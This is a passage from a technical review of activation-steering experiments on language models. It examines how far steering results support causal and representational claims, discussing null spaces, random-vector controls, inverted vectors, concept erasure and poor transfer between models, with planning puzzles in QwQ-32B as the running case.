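Association can also be a poor guide to where an intervention will work. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing attention heads (the units within a layer that move information between tokens) to steer. When they steered Qwen-14B towards refusing requests by adding a difference of averages, the success rate was 46% with heads chosen by patching, 25% with random heads, and 20% with the heads from which a classifier could best read the behaviour. The classifier's choices did better in some other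 tests, so this ranking does not always hold.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims very hard to verify because they require a model of what stays fixed. This is less of an obstacle in a neural network than in medicine. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can run the same puzzle with and without a vector. Rounding errors aside, comparing the two runs shows what the model would have done without the vector. Researchers still can't tell what it would have done without the violent meaning, because nobody knows what the hidden state at "attack" would then have been.

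According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), "causal" methods in interpretability studies are usually "counterfactual interventions", such as activation patching. Despite the name, the average effect of activation patching over many prompts belongs to Pearl's level of intervention, not his level of counterfactuals.

### Controlling a behaviour and representing a concept

Joshi and colleagues call a steering vector that reliably changes a model's behaviour a *control handle*. Such a vector need not correspond to a variable that the model itself computes and uses. For example, holding ice against a thermostat turns the heating on, even though the thermostat has no variable for ice. A steering effect alone therefore doesn't show that the model represents the concept the vector is named after, though researchers often draw that conclusion.

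For the stronger claim, Joshi and colleagues want evidence that the vector works on new kinds of text, that its effects are specific, and that it combines properly with other interventions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) requires that a direction controlling a behaviour produce it when added and suppress it when removed. For the violent sense of "attack", this means that adding the direction to an invented word such as "flixate" should lower accuracy, and removing it from "attack" should raise accuracy. If any disturbance raises accuracy, both changes should raise it.

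The early-layer experiment can't meet these conditions, because it used random vectors and no direction for the association itself.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criterion that a system represents a feature only if it uses information about that feature to perform a particular task. The paper argues that tying representation to one task makes the concept less general. But the narrower concept is useful for replacement words, because a model might use a word's meaning for only some tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused the Mystery prompts as harmful, so it probably used the violent meaning of some words to judge the request, but it might still ignore that meaning when planning.

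According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), if a model performs worse after some information is removed, that is evidence that the model uses the information. But if a misleading meaning interferes with the model's plans, removing it should *improve* performance. Worse performance would suggest that the removed information was useful, perhaps as a label.

### Why many vectors can have the same effect

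Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that even a perfectly reliable steering effect can't single out one direction. Let o(h) be the list of scores that the model gives to every possible next token when the hidden state is h. For a small change,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

J is a matrix called the Jacobian, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate of the hidden state. Each entry is the rate at which one score changes with one coordinate. Now take a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Then

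J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so adding v₀ to the steering vector makes no difference to the output, as far as this approximation goes. The vectors with this property form the *null space* of J. Its dimension is d − rank(J), where d is the number of coordinates and the rank is the number of independent directions in which the scores can move. If the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions have the same effect as v.

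Suppose, for example, that the hidden state has three coordinates and the first measures how violent a word sounds. The model scores two tokens, "attack" and "feast", and the rows of J are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

| Vector added | Change in "attack" score | Change in "feast" score |
|---|---|---|
| v = (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| v₀ = (1, 1, −1) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| v − 2v₀ = (0, −2, 2) | 0 + 2 = 2 | −2 + 2 = 0 |

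The vectors (2, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 2) are perpendicular but have the same effect. A researcher who found (2, 0, 0) would conclude that a violent meaning raises the score of "attack", but a researcher who found (0, −2, 2) would have no reason to mention violence.

### How large the null space is

The algebra is correct, but how much it matters depends on the size of the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they produce the same outputs for every prompt, and J changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose J's rows are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) on a second prompt. The vector (2, 0, 0) still raises "attack" by 2 and leaves "feast" alone, but (0, −2, 2) now also lowers "feast" by 2. Only the zero vector is in both null spaces.

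Each new prompt can shrink the shared null space but never enlarge it. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that all prompts may leave the same directions unused, so more prompts might not help. They illustrate this possibility but don't measure it. In a long reasoning trace, a change to the state at "attack" can also affect every later token, and each of those tokens has its own J. To have no detectable effect, a vector would have to leave the scores unchanged at thousands of positions.

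Even for a single prompt, the null space of J may contain only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath put a typical vocabulary at about 50,000 tokens and a typical hidden state at 2,000 to 8,000 coordinates. J therefore has far more rows than columns, and its rank can equal d, the number of coordinates. They instead use an *effective rank*, which ignores directions whose influence on the output is below a small fraction of the strongest direction's, for example 1%. But a weak direction still has some effect, so a long enough vector along it will change the output.

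They also estimated the effective rank from the wrong matrix. Their figures of 57 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 for Qwen2.5-3B describe how the hidden states vary across 200 prompts, not how the output responds to changes in those states. Pushing a state in a direction in which it rarely varies may still change the output considerably. If the researchers took one state per prompt, the 200 states could vary in at most 200 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have appeared unused regardless of the model.

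The published null-space fractions of 94% and 86% also appear to contain an arithmetic error. They match division by 1,000, but dividing by the number of dimensions would give 99% and 93%. The researchers acknowledge they did not verify the link between this estimate and the null space of J.

The linear approximation is another weak point. *Attribution Patching* reports that it works decently for small parts, such as the output of one attention head, and badly for a whole residual stream. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues note that it is less accurate for attention heads at the first and last layers. Early-layer steering changes the residual stream close to the first layer, so the approximation may be especially poor there.

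A vector can be in the null space of J and still have a large effect. For example, if a score equals the square of a coordinate, its rate of change is zero at zero, but moving the coordinate from zero to 3 raises the score by 9. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of curvature in a model's response to steering. Removing a small part of each steering vector reduced the curvature along it by a median factor of 4, although the new vector pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine above 0.974 in typical settings). Vectors that look nearly interchangeable at low strength may therefore behave differently at high strength.

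### What the tests measured

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steering at the middle layer towards five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They made each steering vector v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and used classifiers to score the outputs. They compared vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

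| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| v against v plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1 (10 vectors per trait) | average d of 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen |
| The same with 50 random vectors per trait | average d from 0.08 to 0.29, above 0.2 in three of ten cases |
| v against the main direction in which the states vary | d up to 0.25, above 0.2 in two of ten cases |
| v against v plus a perpendicular vector, on three kinds of prompt | mostly small, but about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind |

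The effects in the top two rows may be small because the added vectors are short relative to v. They have length 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of v. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6°, so the test would compare two nearly identical vectors.

The most striking result is in the third row, for sentiment in Llama. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, but d was only 0.19. The second vector is a principal component, so the software could equally have returned its exact opposite. By the linear approximation, a vector and its opposite have opposite effects, so there is no reason for the one returned to push the trait in the intended direction. Small differences in all ten cases are easier to explain if neither vector did much. Two vectors that have no effect always look equivalent,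 so the comparison is informative only if both clearly beat no steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but they don't tabulate the unsteered scores.

They attribute the values of 0.7 to greater variance in the classifier scores for those traits. But d is a difference divided by a standard deviation, so greater variance should make it smaller.

A more direct test, in an appendix, measures how far the token scores move. This time, the perpendicular vectors were as long as v. For formality in Qwen, v moved the scores by 43.7 units, and adding a perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. Over all ten cases, the perpendicular vectors moved the scores 54% to 105% as far as v did, whereas a vector in the null space would not have moved them at all.

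The researchers instead emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector did. But replacing v both removes one vector and adds another. If these two changes have perpendicular effects on the scores, the expected distance for formality in Qwen is √(43.7² + 40.9²) ≈ 59.9, close to the measured 57.8. Replacing v would then change the scores more than adding a perpendicular vector, even if every vector had a large effect.

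### A real effect with an unsettled name

A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these criticisms. Experimenters usually reduce a model's output to one number, such as a formality score or the probability of a correct plan. J then has a single row, g, and the effect of a small vector is αg·v. All vectors with the same dot product with g have the same effect, so the effect leaves d − 1 dimensions of v undetermined, or about 5,000 in QwQ-32B. Averaging over many puzzles replaces g with its average, but J still has only one row.

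Even a real, repeatable gain in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show what the vector does. The same gain could occur because the vector weakens the associations, separates the labels, or breaks up repetitive reasoning.

Measuring more outcomes narrows the possibilities, because each outcome adds a row to the matrix. For a Mystery puzzle, researchers could count how often the everyday sense of "attack" appears in the trace, how often the model confuses two actions, and how many runs get stuck in a loop. Joshi and colleagues give the analogy of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, so that only a magnet can reveal that one is magnetised.

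### Interventions that change several things at once

An ideal intervention would change the association of "attack" and affect accuracy in no other way. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, set out the standard definition, from the philosopher James Woodward. To test whether X affects Y, an intervention must meet four conditions:

1. It causes a change in X.
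2. It overrides X's other causes.
3. It affects Y only through X.
4. It is independent of Y's other causes.

An intervention is *fat-handed* if it affects Y along two or more paths. For example, moving a plant to a sunny window changes both its light and its temperature, so if it grows faster, we can't tell which change mattered.

In the early-layer experiment, X is the strength of the association and Y is accuracy. Random vectors may meet the first condition, although nobody has checked. They fail the second because the prompt and the unsteered mentions still supply the word's ordinary meaning. The third is the biggest problem, since the vectors also alter the labels and may redirect the reasoning. They meet the fourth because they are unrelated to how hard a puzzle is. Joshi and colleagues add that steering can change how the rest of the network processes a state, so the effect may depend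 on where and how strongly the experimenter steers.

Editing the text instead of the hidden states doesn't solve the problem. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) recommends editing text because it is hard or even impossible to tell whether a change to hidden states altered only the intended property. But for replacement words, editing the text means going back to renaming, which can also change how common the words are and how many tokens they take up.

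Vectors built for a particular meaning have similar side effects. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the prompts used to make a steering vector often differ in length, syntax and task framing as well as meaning. A violence vector made from "assault" and "ambush" might partly capture that these words are less common than the neutral verbs.

One remedy is to combine interventions with different side effects, such as renaming, which alters the tokens, and noise, which blurs the labels. If both raised accuracy in proportion to how much they weakened the association, their side effects would be a less likely explanation for the gains.

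There may also be no clean intervention. Baumgartner and Gebharter discuss the mimosa, a plant that moves when potassium leaves certain cells and their pressure drops. Touching the plant changes its movement and its cells together, because the movement consists of what the cells do. They argue that if every known way of changing a whole also changes its parts, that is evidence that the parts make up the whole.

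Something similar could be true of a word's hidden state. If every vector that weakens the violent sense of "attack" also makes the word harder to tell from "feast", the model may store the association and the label in the same numbers. The question of which one affects accuracy might then have no answer at that layer.

### Swapping in a matched state

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a variable's value, from soft ones, which change how the model computes it. Steering is soft because the steered activation, h + αv, still depends on the original word. An *interchange intervention* is a hard form of patching that replaces an activation with its value from another input. For a full test, the experimenter also writes down a causal model beforehand, uses it to predict the result of each replacement, and checks how often the network's output matches the prediction.

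In a small example from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a simple logical model receives the inputs false and true, and setting one internal variable to true changes its answer to true. In the corresponding network, an internal unit has the value −0.34 and the output is −1.2, where a negative output means false. Changing that value to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which means true, matching the logical model's answer.

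For replacement words, the causal model would give each word a label, an association and a role. The experimenter would swap only the associations of gardening words and invented words, so that "flixate" took on the ordinary meaning of "plant" while both words kept their labels. If ordinary meanings interfere, accuracy should rise for the gardening words and fall for the invented ones. If they don't, accuracy should change little for either. If any disturbance helps, it should rise for both.

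Swapping the whole hidden state would move the label too, so the experimenter would have to find a smaller set of directions that contains the association and swap only the part of the state along those directions. Such a swap can still produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

The search for the right directions raises a deeper objection. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines whether matching a network to a causal model is enough to explain how the network works when the mapping between them can be non-linear. A flexible enough mapping could learn to produce the predicted answers itself, so the test would succeed whatever the network normally did. Allowing only linear mappings reduces this risk, but the test would miss an association the model stores non-linearly.

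Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' method could make the result easier to measure. They use pairs of prompts that differ at one token, such as instructions to plant a bomb or a flower. After swapping in an attention head's output, they compare the probabilities of two fixed responses. In a Mystery puzzle, researchers could compare the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect plan at the same point in the trace, which would avoid much of the noise of generating another 16,000 tokens. Matching the states would still be awkward because invented words usually have more tokens than common ones.

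### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure removes everything that a linear classifier can detect about a concept. The experimenter trains a classifier to recognise the concept, takes the direction u that it relies on (scaled to length 1), and removes that component from each hidden state:

h′ = h − (h·u)u.

A new classifier may find the concept along another direction, so the experimenter repeats the process until no linear classifier does better than chance. Researchers call this method *amnesic probing* when they use it to test a model's behaviour. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes an example in which researchers erased grammatical number (singular or plural) at different layers of the language model BERT and measured how well it could still make words agree.

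Erasure is a more targeted test of interference than random noise, which shrinks the association and the label by the same factor. But erasure can still damage labels. If the states at two words are (6, 1) and (1, 1), and the first coordinate measures hostility, erasing hostility turns both into (0, 1), making the two words indistinguishable.

The gardening and legal namings would partly avoid this problem. All four action words in each naming belong to the same domain, so erasing that domain should leave most of the differences between the words intact. Researchers could erase each domain from both namings, and interference would predict the following pattern.

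| Naming | Erase gardening | Erase law |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening words | accuracy rises | little change |
| Legal words | little change | accuracy rises |

If any disturbance helps, accuracy should rise in all four cells. If erasure mainly does damage, it should fall in all four.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. Later layers might recover the domain from information that a linear classifier can't detect, or from mentions that the experimenter left unedited. The gardening words may also mislead the model by suggesting that planting comes before harvesting. That idea depends on the differences between the words, so it could remain after the model has lost the information that they are all about gardening.

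In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested erasure on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They knew which information should matter because certain features of the sentences logically determine the right answer. They describe several pitfalls that had obscured how well such experiments work and introduce the reverse method, *mnestic probing*, which deletes everything except the directions the classifier has found.

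For Mystery puzzles, this would mean keeping only the directions that distinguish the replacement words from one another. It would remove ordinary meanings that nobody thought to look for, except any part that also helps tell the words apart. But a hidden state reduced to a few directions is very different from anything the model normally processes, and the damage could easily outweigh the benefit of removing interference.

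## How steering tests have misled

In several studies of other models, researchers could check what a steering vector did. Some vectors had a different effect from the one their construction implied, and random vectors were not always harmless controls.

### Random vectors that change the result

Jung and colleagues used a learned vector to steer OLMo-3.1-32B towards stories with more social events, such as new alliances or conflicts, and measured the share of each story's events that were social. Their control was a single random vector of the same length, perpendicular to the learned one. At the two highest steering strengths, the random vector lowered this share by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points, and both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero.

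They published the learned vector's effect relative to no steering and relative to the random vector. Subtracting one from the other gives the random vector's own effect at each strength:

| Steering strength | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from the random vector (points) | +1.6 | −1.9 | −2.8 | −3.1 | −6.6 | −7.8 |

The first four values could be noise, but the steady decline looks like a real effect of this particular vector. Of the 100 stories written at each of the two highest strengths, the automatic quality check flagged one, for repetition. A random vector can therefore shift an outcome by several points without visibly disrupting the text. The average early-layer gain in QwQ-32B was at most about 3 points, although the two experiments measure different things and probably used different strengths.

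The choice of baseline also changed whether adding or subtracting the learned vector seemed to have the larger effect. At strength 16, adding it raised the social share by 17.1 points compared with no steering, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4 points. Compared with the random vector, adding it raised the share by 23.7 points and subtracting it lowered the share by 17.8 points.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) steered Gemma-2-9B-IT towards explaining things by analogy. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5 on the quality of the analogy, fluency and relevance to the question. The learned vector raised the combined score from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of equal length left it at about 3.22 at every strength up to 2. But the learned vector made the score collapse at strengths of 1.5 and above, so vectors of the same length differed greatly in how much they disrupted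 the answers.

The two studies' results may differ because the studies measured different outcomes. A random vector is unlikely to make a model produce good analogies, but the share of social events and accuracy on a long puzzle can both change for many reasons.

The number of random vectors a control needs depends on its purpose. To show that a learned vector is special, researchers can check whether it beats 20 random ones at a single layer, or 60 at each layer if they test three layers with a Bonferroni correction. The reasoning is the same as for the 20 unsteered runs.

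In the early-layer test, however, the random vectors are the treatment, so researchers need their average effect. Suppose one set of random vectors serves all fourteen namings. The number of sets needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of δ is about

K = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + s²)/δ²,

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between sets and s is the measurement noise for one set. With s = 1.1 points, as at layer 20, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 10 sets if τ is 2 points and 34 if τ is 4. Nobody has measured τ for QwQ-32B. The unsteered run would need repeating too.

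Kharlapenko and colleagues may have tested more random directions than it seems. Each set contains nine vectors, one for each of four actions and five predicates. If they drew a new set for every naming, their average at each layer covers fourteen sets, or 126 vectors. If they reused one set, the result could reflect a peculiarity of those nine vectors.

### Vectors that work backwards

A vector that detects a concept can suppress that concept when added to a model's activations. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, 2026) searched the attention heads of three models for such cases, using five concepts including truthfulness and wealth-seeking. They measured detection as the chance that a text with the concept scores higher along the vector than a text without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

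One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking answers with a score of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour those answers less. The researchers found three such inverted vectors for each of the fifteen combinations of model and concept, choosing them on one set of questions and testing them on another. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but because the search stopped at three per combination, it doesn't show how common these vectors are.

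A second experiment suggests that inverted vectors are common enough to matter. Torop and colleagues took an established method that steers many attention heads at once and reversed the vectors that seemed inverted. Results improved in 27 of 30 tests.

The inverted vectors were identified by recording how attention heads in later layers responded before the model wrote anything. Adding a normal vector usually increased those heads' response to the concept, while adding an inverted one reduced it. This method classified 81% of 90 vectors correctly.

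The same problem could reverse the conclusion of a more targeted interference test, such as subtracting a "violence" vector from "attack" in the early layers. Researchers need to know what the subtraction did to the violent meaning before they can interpret the model's accuracy.

| What later layers register | If accuracy rises | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Less violence | Supports interference | Counts against it, unless the label was damaged |
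| More violence | Counts against interference | Supports it, unless the label was damaged |

Torop and colleagues steered the outputs of attention heads, so it is unclear how often inversion occurs in the early residual stream. Random vectors have no intended direction to reverse, so inversion affects follow-up tests more than the original result.

Steering in only one direction can also hide a general breakdown. In a pilot experiment with Gemma-4-31B, Jung and colleagues found that the social share fell by 13.9 points when they subtracted the learned vector at strength 8, and by 11.7 points when they added it. The subtraction result alone would have looked like successful suppression, but the text broke down in 29 of 30 stories after subtraction and in 22 of 30 after addition. A random vector of the same length caused no such breakdown, so the random control alone would not have revealed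 the problem.

Kharlapenko and colleagues added role vectors at some layers and tokens and subtracted them at others. Adding and subtracting them at the same layers and tokens would show whether the two operations have opposite effects.

### Strengthening an existing preference

A vector may also strengthen whichever answer the model already prefers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, group together all the texts a model could write that lead to the same answer and call the group an *answer basin*. Its mass is their total probability:

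m(a) = sum of P(text) over all texts that give answer a.

If a model reaches the answer 12 by two routes with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and the answer 15 by one route with probability 0.4, then 12 is the more likely answer, with a total probability of 0.5, even though the most likely route leads to 15.

Yu and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state at wrong answers from the average at correct answers, then added the resulting vector to Gemma-3-4B-PT on questions about social bias and safety. Adding the vector shifted the model toward whichever answer already had more probability mass, even when that answer was wrong.

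Steering would produce this pattern if it made whichever answer the model already rates as more likely even more likely. Suppose it multiplies the log odds between two answers by 1.5. A correct answer with a probability of 60% rises to 65%, and one at 40% falls to 35%. Average accuracy could then improve simply because the correct answer starts above 50% on most questions.

The vectors need not have come from correct answers. Yu and colleagues trained classifiers only on pairs of wrong answers, to recognise which of the two the model assigned the higher probability. On new science questions, the classifier for Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for picking the answer with the highest average log probability per token. A vector can therefore appear to represent correctness when it mainly tracks the model's preferences.

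Yu and colleagues conclude that this is what vectors for correctness, safety and social bias generally capture. The reversal is good evidence that this is true of the vector they tested, but they tested it on only one small model and two datasets. They also studied vectors for properties of whole answers, which may work differently from vectors for the meaning of a word.

The role vectors in QwQ-32B are partly protected from this problem. They come from solved puzzles, so they could contain a general signal that the reasoning is going well, but subtracting the average over all actions removes any signal the actions share. Greedy decoding also helps because sharpening the final token probabilities doesn't change which token is most probable, though sharpening in earlier layers could still affect the choice.

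For the random vectors, the concern is the one that arose with type prediction: noise can raise accuracy simply because the model usually fails. If the model solves a share p of the puzzles, and noise breaks a share b of those solutions and fixes a share f of the failures, then

gain = (1 − p)f − pb.

Accuracy averages about 25% across the fourteen namings in the steering experiment. At that level, noise raises accuracy whenever the share of failed puzzles it fixes is more than a third of the share of solved puzzles it breaks. For example, noise that fixes 5% of the failed puzzles and breaks 9% of the solved ones raises accuracy by 1.5 points. On the ordinary puzzles, the same rates would lower accuracy by 8.4 points.

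### States the model does not normally produce

A model's hidden states fill only a small part of the space available to them, and a steering vector can push a state outside that part. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues studied this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" At layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average states for the seven answers form a loop in calendar order.

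Ordinary steering moves along a straight line, which cuts across the loop. If the loop were a perfect circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday would be 154° apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them would be only cos 77° ≈ 0.22 from the centre. A state there doesn't clearly represent any day.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight paths with paths that followed the loop. The model's answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday along the loop. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and on some paths unrelated words became more probable than any single day. They found the same contrast with months, letters and ages. The figures below measure how far the outputs differed from those the model gives without steering, summed over the path.

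| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Both paths start and end at the same states, so the problem arises in between. The mixing formula in the QwQ-32B experiment also produces an in-between state.

Adding a random vector is even less likely to keep the state among normal ones. If the states at a layer vary mainly in 100 of 5,000 dimensions, on average 2% of a random vector's squared length lies in those 100. The other 98% moves the state in directions in which states normally vary little. Rescaling restores the state's length but doesn't bring it back among normal states.

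The results for layer 28, near the end of a 32-layer model, don't carry over directly to the early layers. Before the first layer, each token has one fixed vector, so the normal states are separate points. As the layers add context, each point spreads into a cloud. A large enough turn at layer 5 could move the vector for "attack" out of its cloud and into a state that corresponds to no word.

If the model can no longer recognise the word, it might rely more on the rules in the prompt and answer more accurately. This resembles the interference explanation, but it could also happen with an invented word that has no misleading meaning. Failing to recognise the word might also activate hidden pathways.

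### What later layers do with an early change

A change to an early layer's activations passes through every later layer before it affects the output. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, followed such changes through Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 28-layer mathematics model. They kept the model's weights fixed and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector at a time, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They reported average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

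| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering, random sampling | 14.3% |
| No steering, most probable token | 24.8% |
| Vector at the first layer | 35.1% |
| Vector at the 17th layer | 40.1% |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% |
| Training all the weights | 43.8% |

Steering at the first layer raised accuracy by almost 21 points, so later layers don't necessarily cancel out an early change. But all the steered results used random sampling, and always taking the most probable token raised accuracy by 10.5 points without steering. Some of the steering gain may therefore come from making the model's choices less random. The QwQ-32B experiment avoids this problem because its steered and unsteered runs both took the most probable token.

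Sinii and colleagues also measured the direction of the change at each later layer. One layer after the intervention, the changes at different tokens pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity to their mean of at least 0.8. They then spread out, although the average stayed above 0.3. They also became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained at those later layers, so an early vector does not simply turn into the vector that works best later on.

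Vectors added at very different depths had similar effects by the end of the network. Excluding the last layer's vector, the average changes to the final hidden state had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.75. A vector can therefore work at one layer even if the model's problem lies at another. If adding random vectors at layer 5 helps QwQ-32B, the benefit could come from a change in how it plans at layer 40.

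A pattern across layers can also have a technical cause. The vectors at layers 23 and 24 (counting from 0) reached only about 21%, compared with 35.5% just before and 38.2% just after. Sinii and colleagues traced the dip to a normalisation step, which rescales the hidden state as it enters the next layer. With so few layers tested in QwQ-32B, a similar local effect could explain why the random vectors' effects differed between layers 10 and 20.

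Small differences in how much each layer scales a change can determine whether the change grows or fades. Suppose every layer multiplies the size of a change by the same factor. Over the 54 layers between layer 10 and the end of QwQ-32B, a factor of 0.95 leaves about 6% of the change, while a factor of 1.05 makes it about 14 times larger. Real layers don't share one constant factor, and attention also carries the change to other tokens, but the example shows why the strength of an early vector is a poor guide to the size of its final effect.

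Later layers may also compensate for damage, an effect researchers call *self-repair*. Suppose one component normally adds 3 to the score of the right action and a backup adds nothing. If removing the first component makes the backup add 2, the score drops by only 1, so the first component seems to contribute only a third of what it normally does. Something similar may explain why Mazaheri's early patches failed to change the answer.

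In the early-layer test, self-repair could hide interference if later layers restore the violent sense of "attack" from the prompt.

### When one word accounts for the gain

In Sinii and colleagues' study, the last-layer vector raised accuracy by about 15 points, largely by making the model more likely to start its solution with "To". When the researchers removed the vector and instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, roughly three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the equivalent word was "Step", and adding it also improved accuracy.

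Xu found a similar effect when making the analogy vector. The direction for the word "Imagine" accounted for only about 10% of the vector's length, but at steering strengths above 2 it overwhelmed the rest and made the output collapse. The cross-naming vectors in QwQ-32B could have the same weakness, because in early layers they may consist mostly of leftovers from individual words.

Early-layer steering in QwQ-32B could also raise accuracy by changing a single word of the model's output. To test this, researchers could find the first token at which the steered and unsteered runs differ, put the steered run's token into the unsteered run at that point, and let it continue without steering. If accuracy rose as much as with steering, the changed word would be enough to explain the gain, without any lasting change to how the model represents "attack". Rounding errors can also change tokens,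 so as a control, researchers should repeat the procedure with a second unsteered run in place of the steered one.

### Results that do not carry over

Steering vectors made in the same way can work well for one behaviour and fail for another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked better when the activation differences averaged to make each vector pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two answers overlapped less along that vector.

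Braun also tried seven ways of writing the prompts used to make the vectors. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well overall, which illustrates the argument that many vectors can have the same effect. They also tended to succeed and fail on the same sets of questions.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested whether researchers can predict success before steering. Their measure is a signal-to-noise ratio:

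SNR = (distance between the two group averages)² ÷ (total variance of group 1 + total variance of group 2).

Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the answers. In artificial data with a known true direction, a higher ratio also meant the steering vector lay closer to that direction. These are correlations, so they don't show that increasing the separation would improve steering.

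The ratio would still be useful for a test that targets the violent sense of "attack". If violent and neutral verbs barely separate at layer 5, the vector is probably a poor estimate of that sense. If steering with it then failed to raise accuracy, that would be weak evidence about interference. The same limitation applies to role vectors from the first few layers.

Results from one model also transfer poorly to others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Two of the methods compress a prompt's worked examples into a vector, then add or patch it into the model's activations as it processes a prompt without examples. The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the accuracy the model reached with five examples in the prompt.

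| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer. The third method, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual by comparing the predictions of early and late layers. Its original study tested only the first Llama family and reported that DoLa raised the 7B model's score on one measure of truthfulness from 0.41 to 0.64. After Da Silva and colleagues corrected a scoring error, the 0.64 fell to 0.52, and most other models gained little or nothing.

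Even closely related models can respond in opposite ways. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors on one version of Qwen2.5-7B and added them to other versions. Vectors from the base model gave the instruction-tuned version 55% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but vectors from the mathematics version lowered the instruction-tuned version's accuracy.

If a second model showed no early-layer gain, that would not prove that QwQ-32B's gain was due to chance, because the same layers and steering strength might not suit the second model. Researchers would have to choose both again for it.
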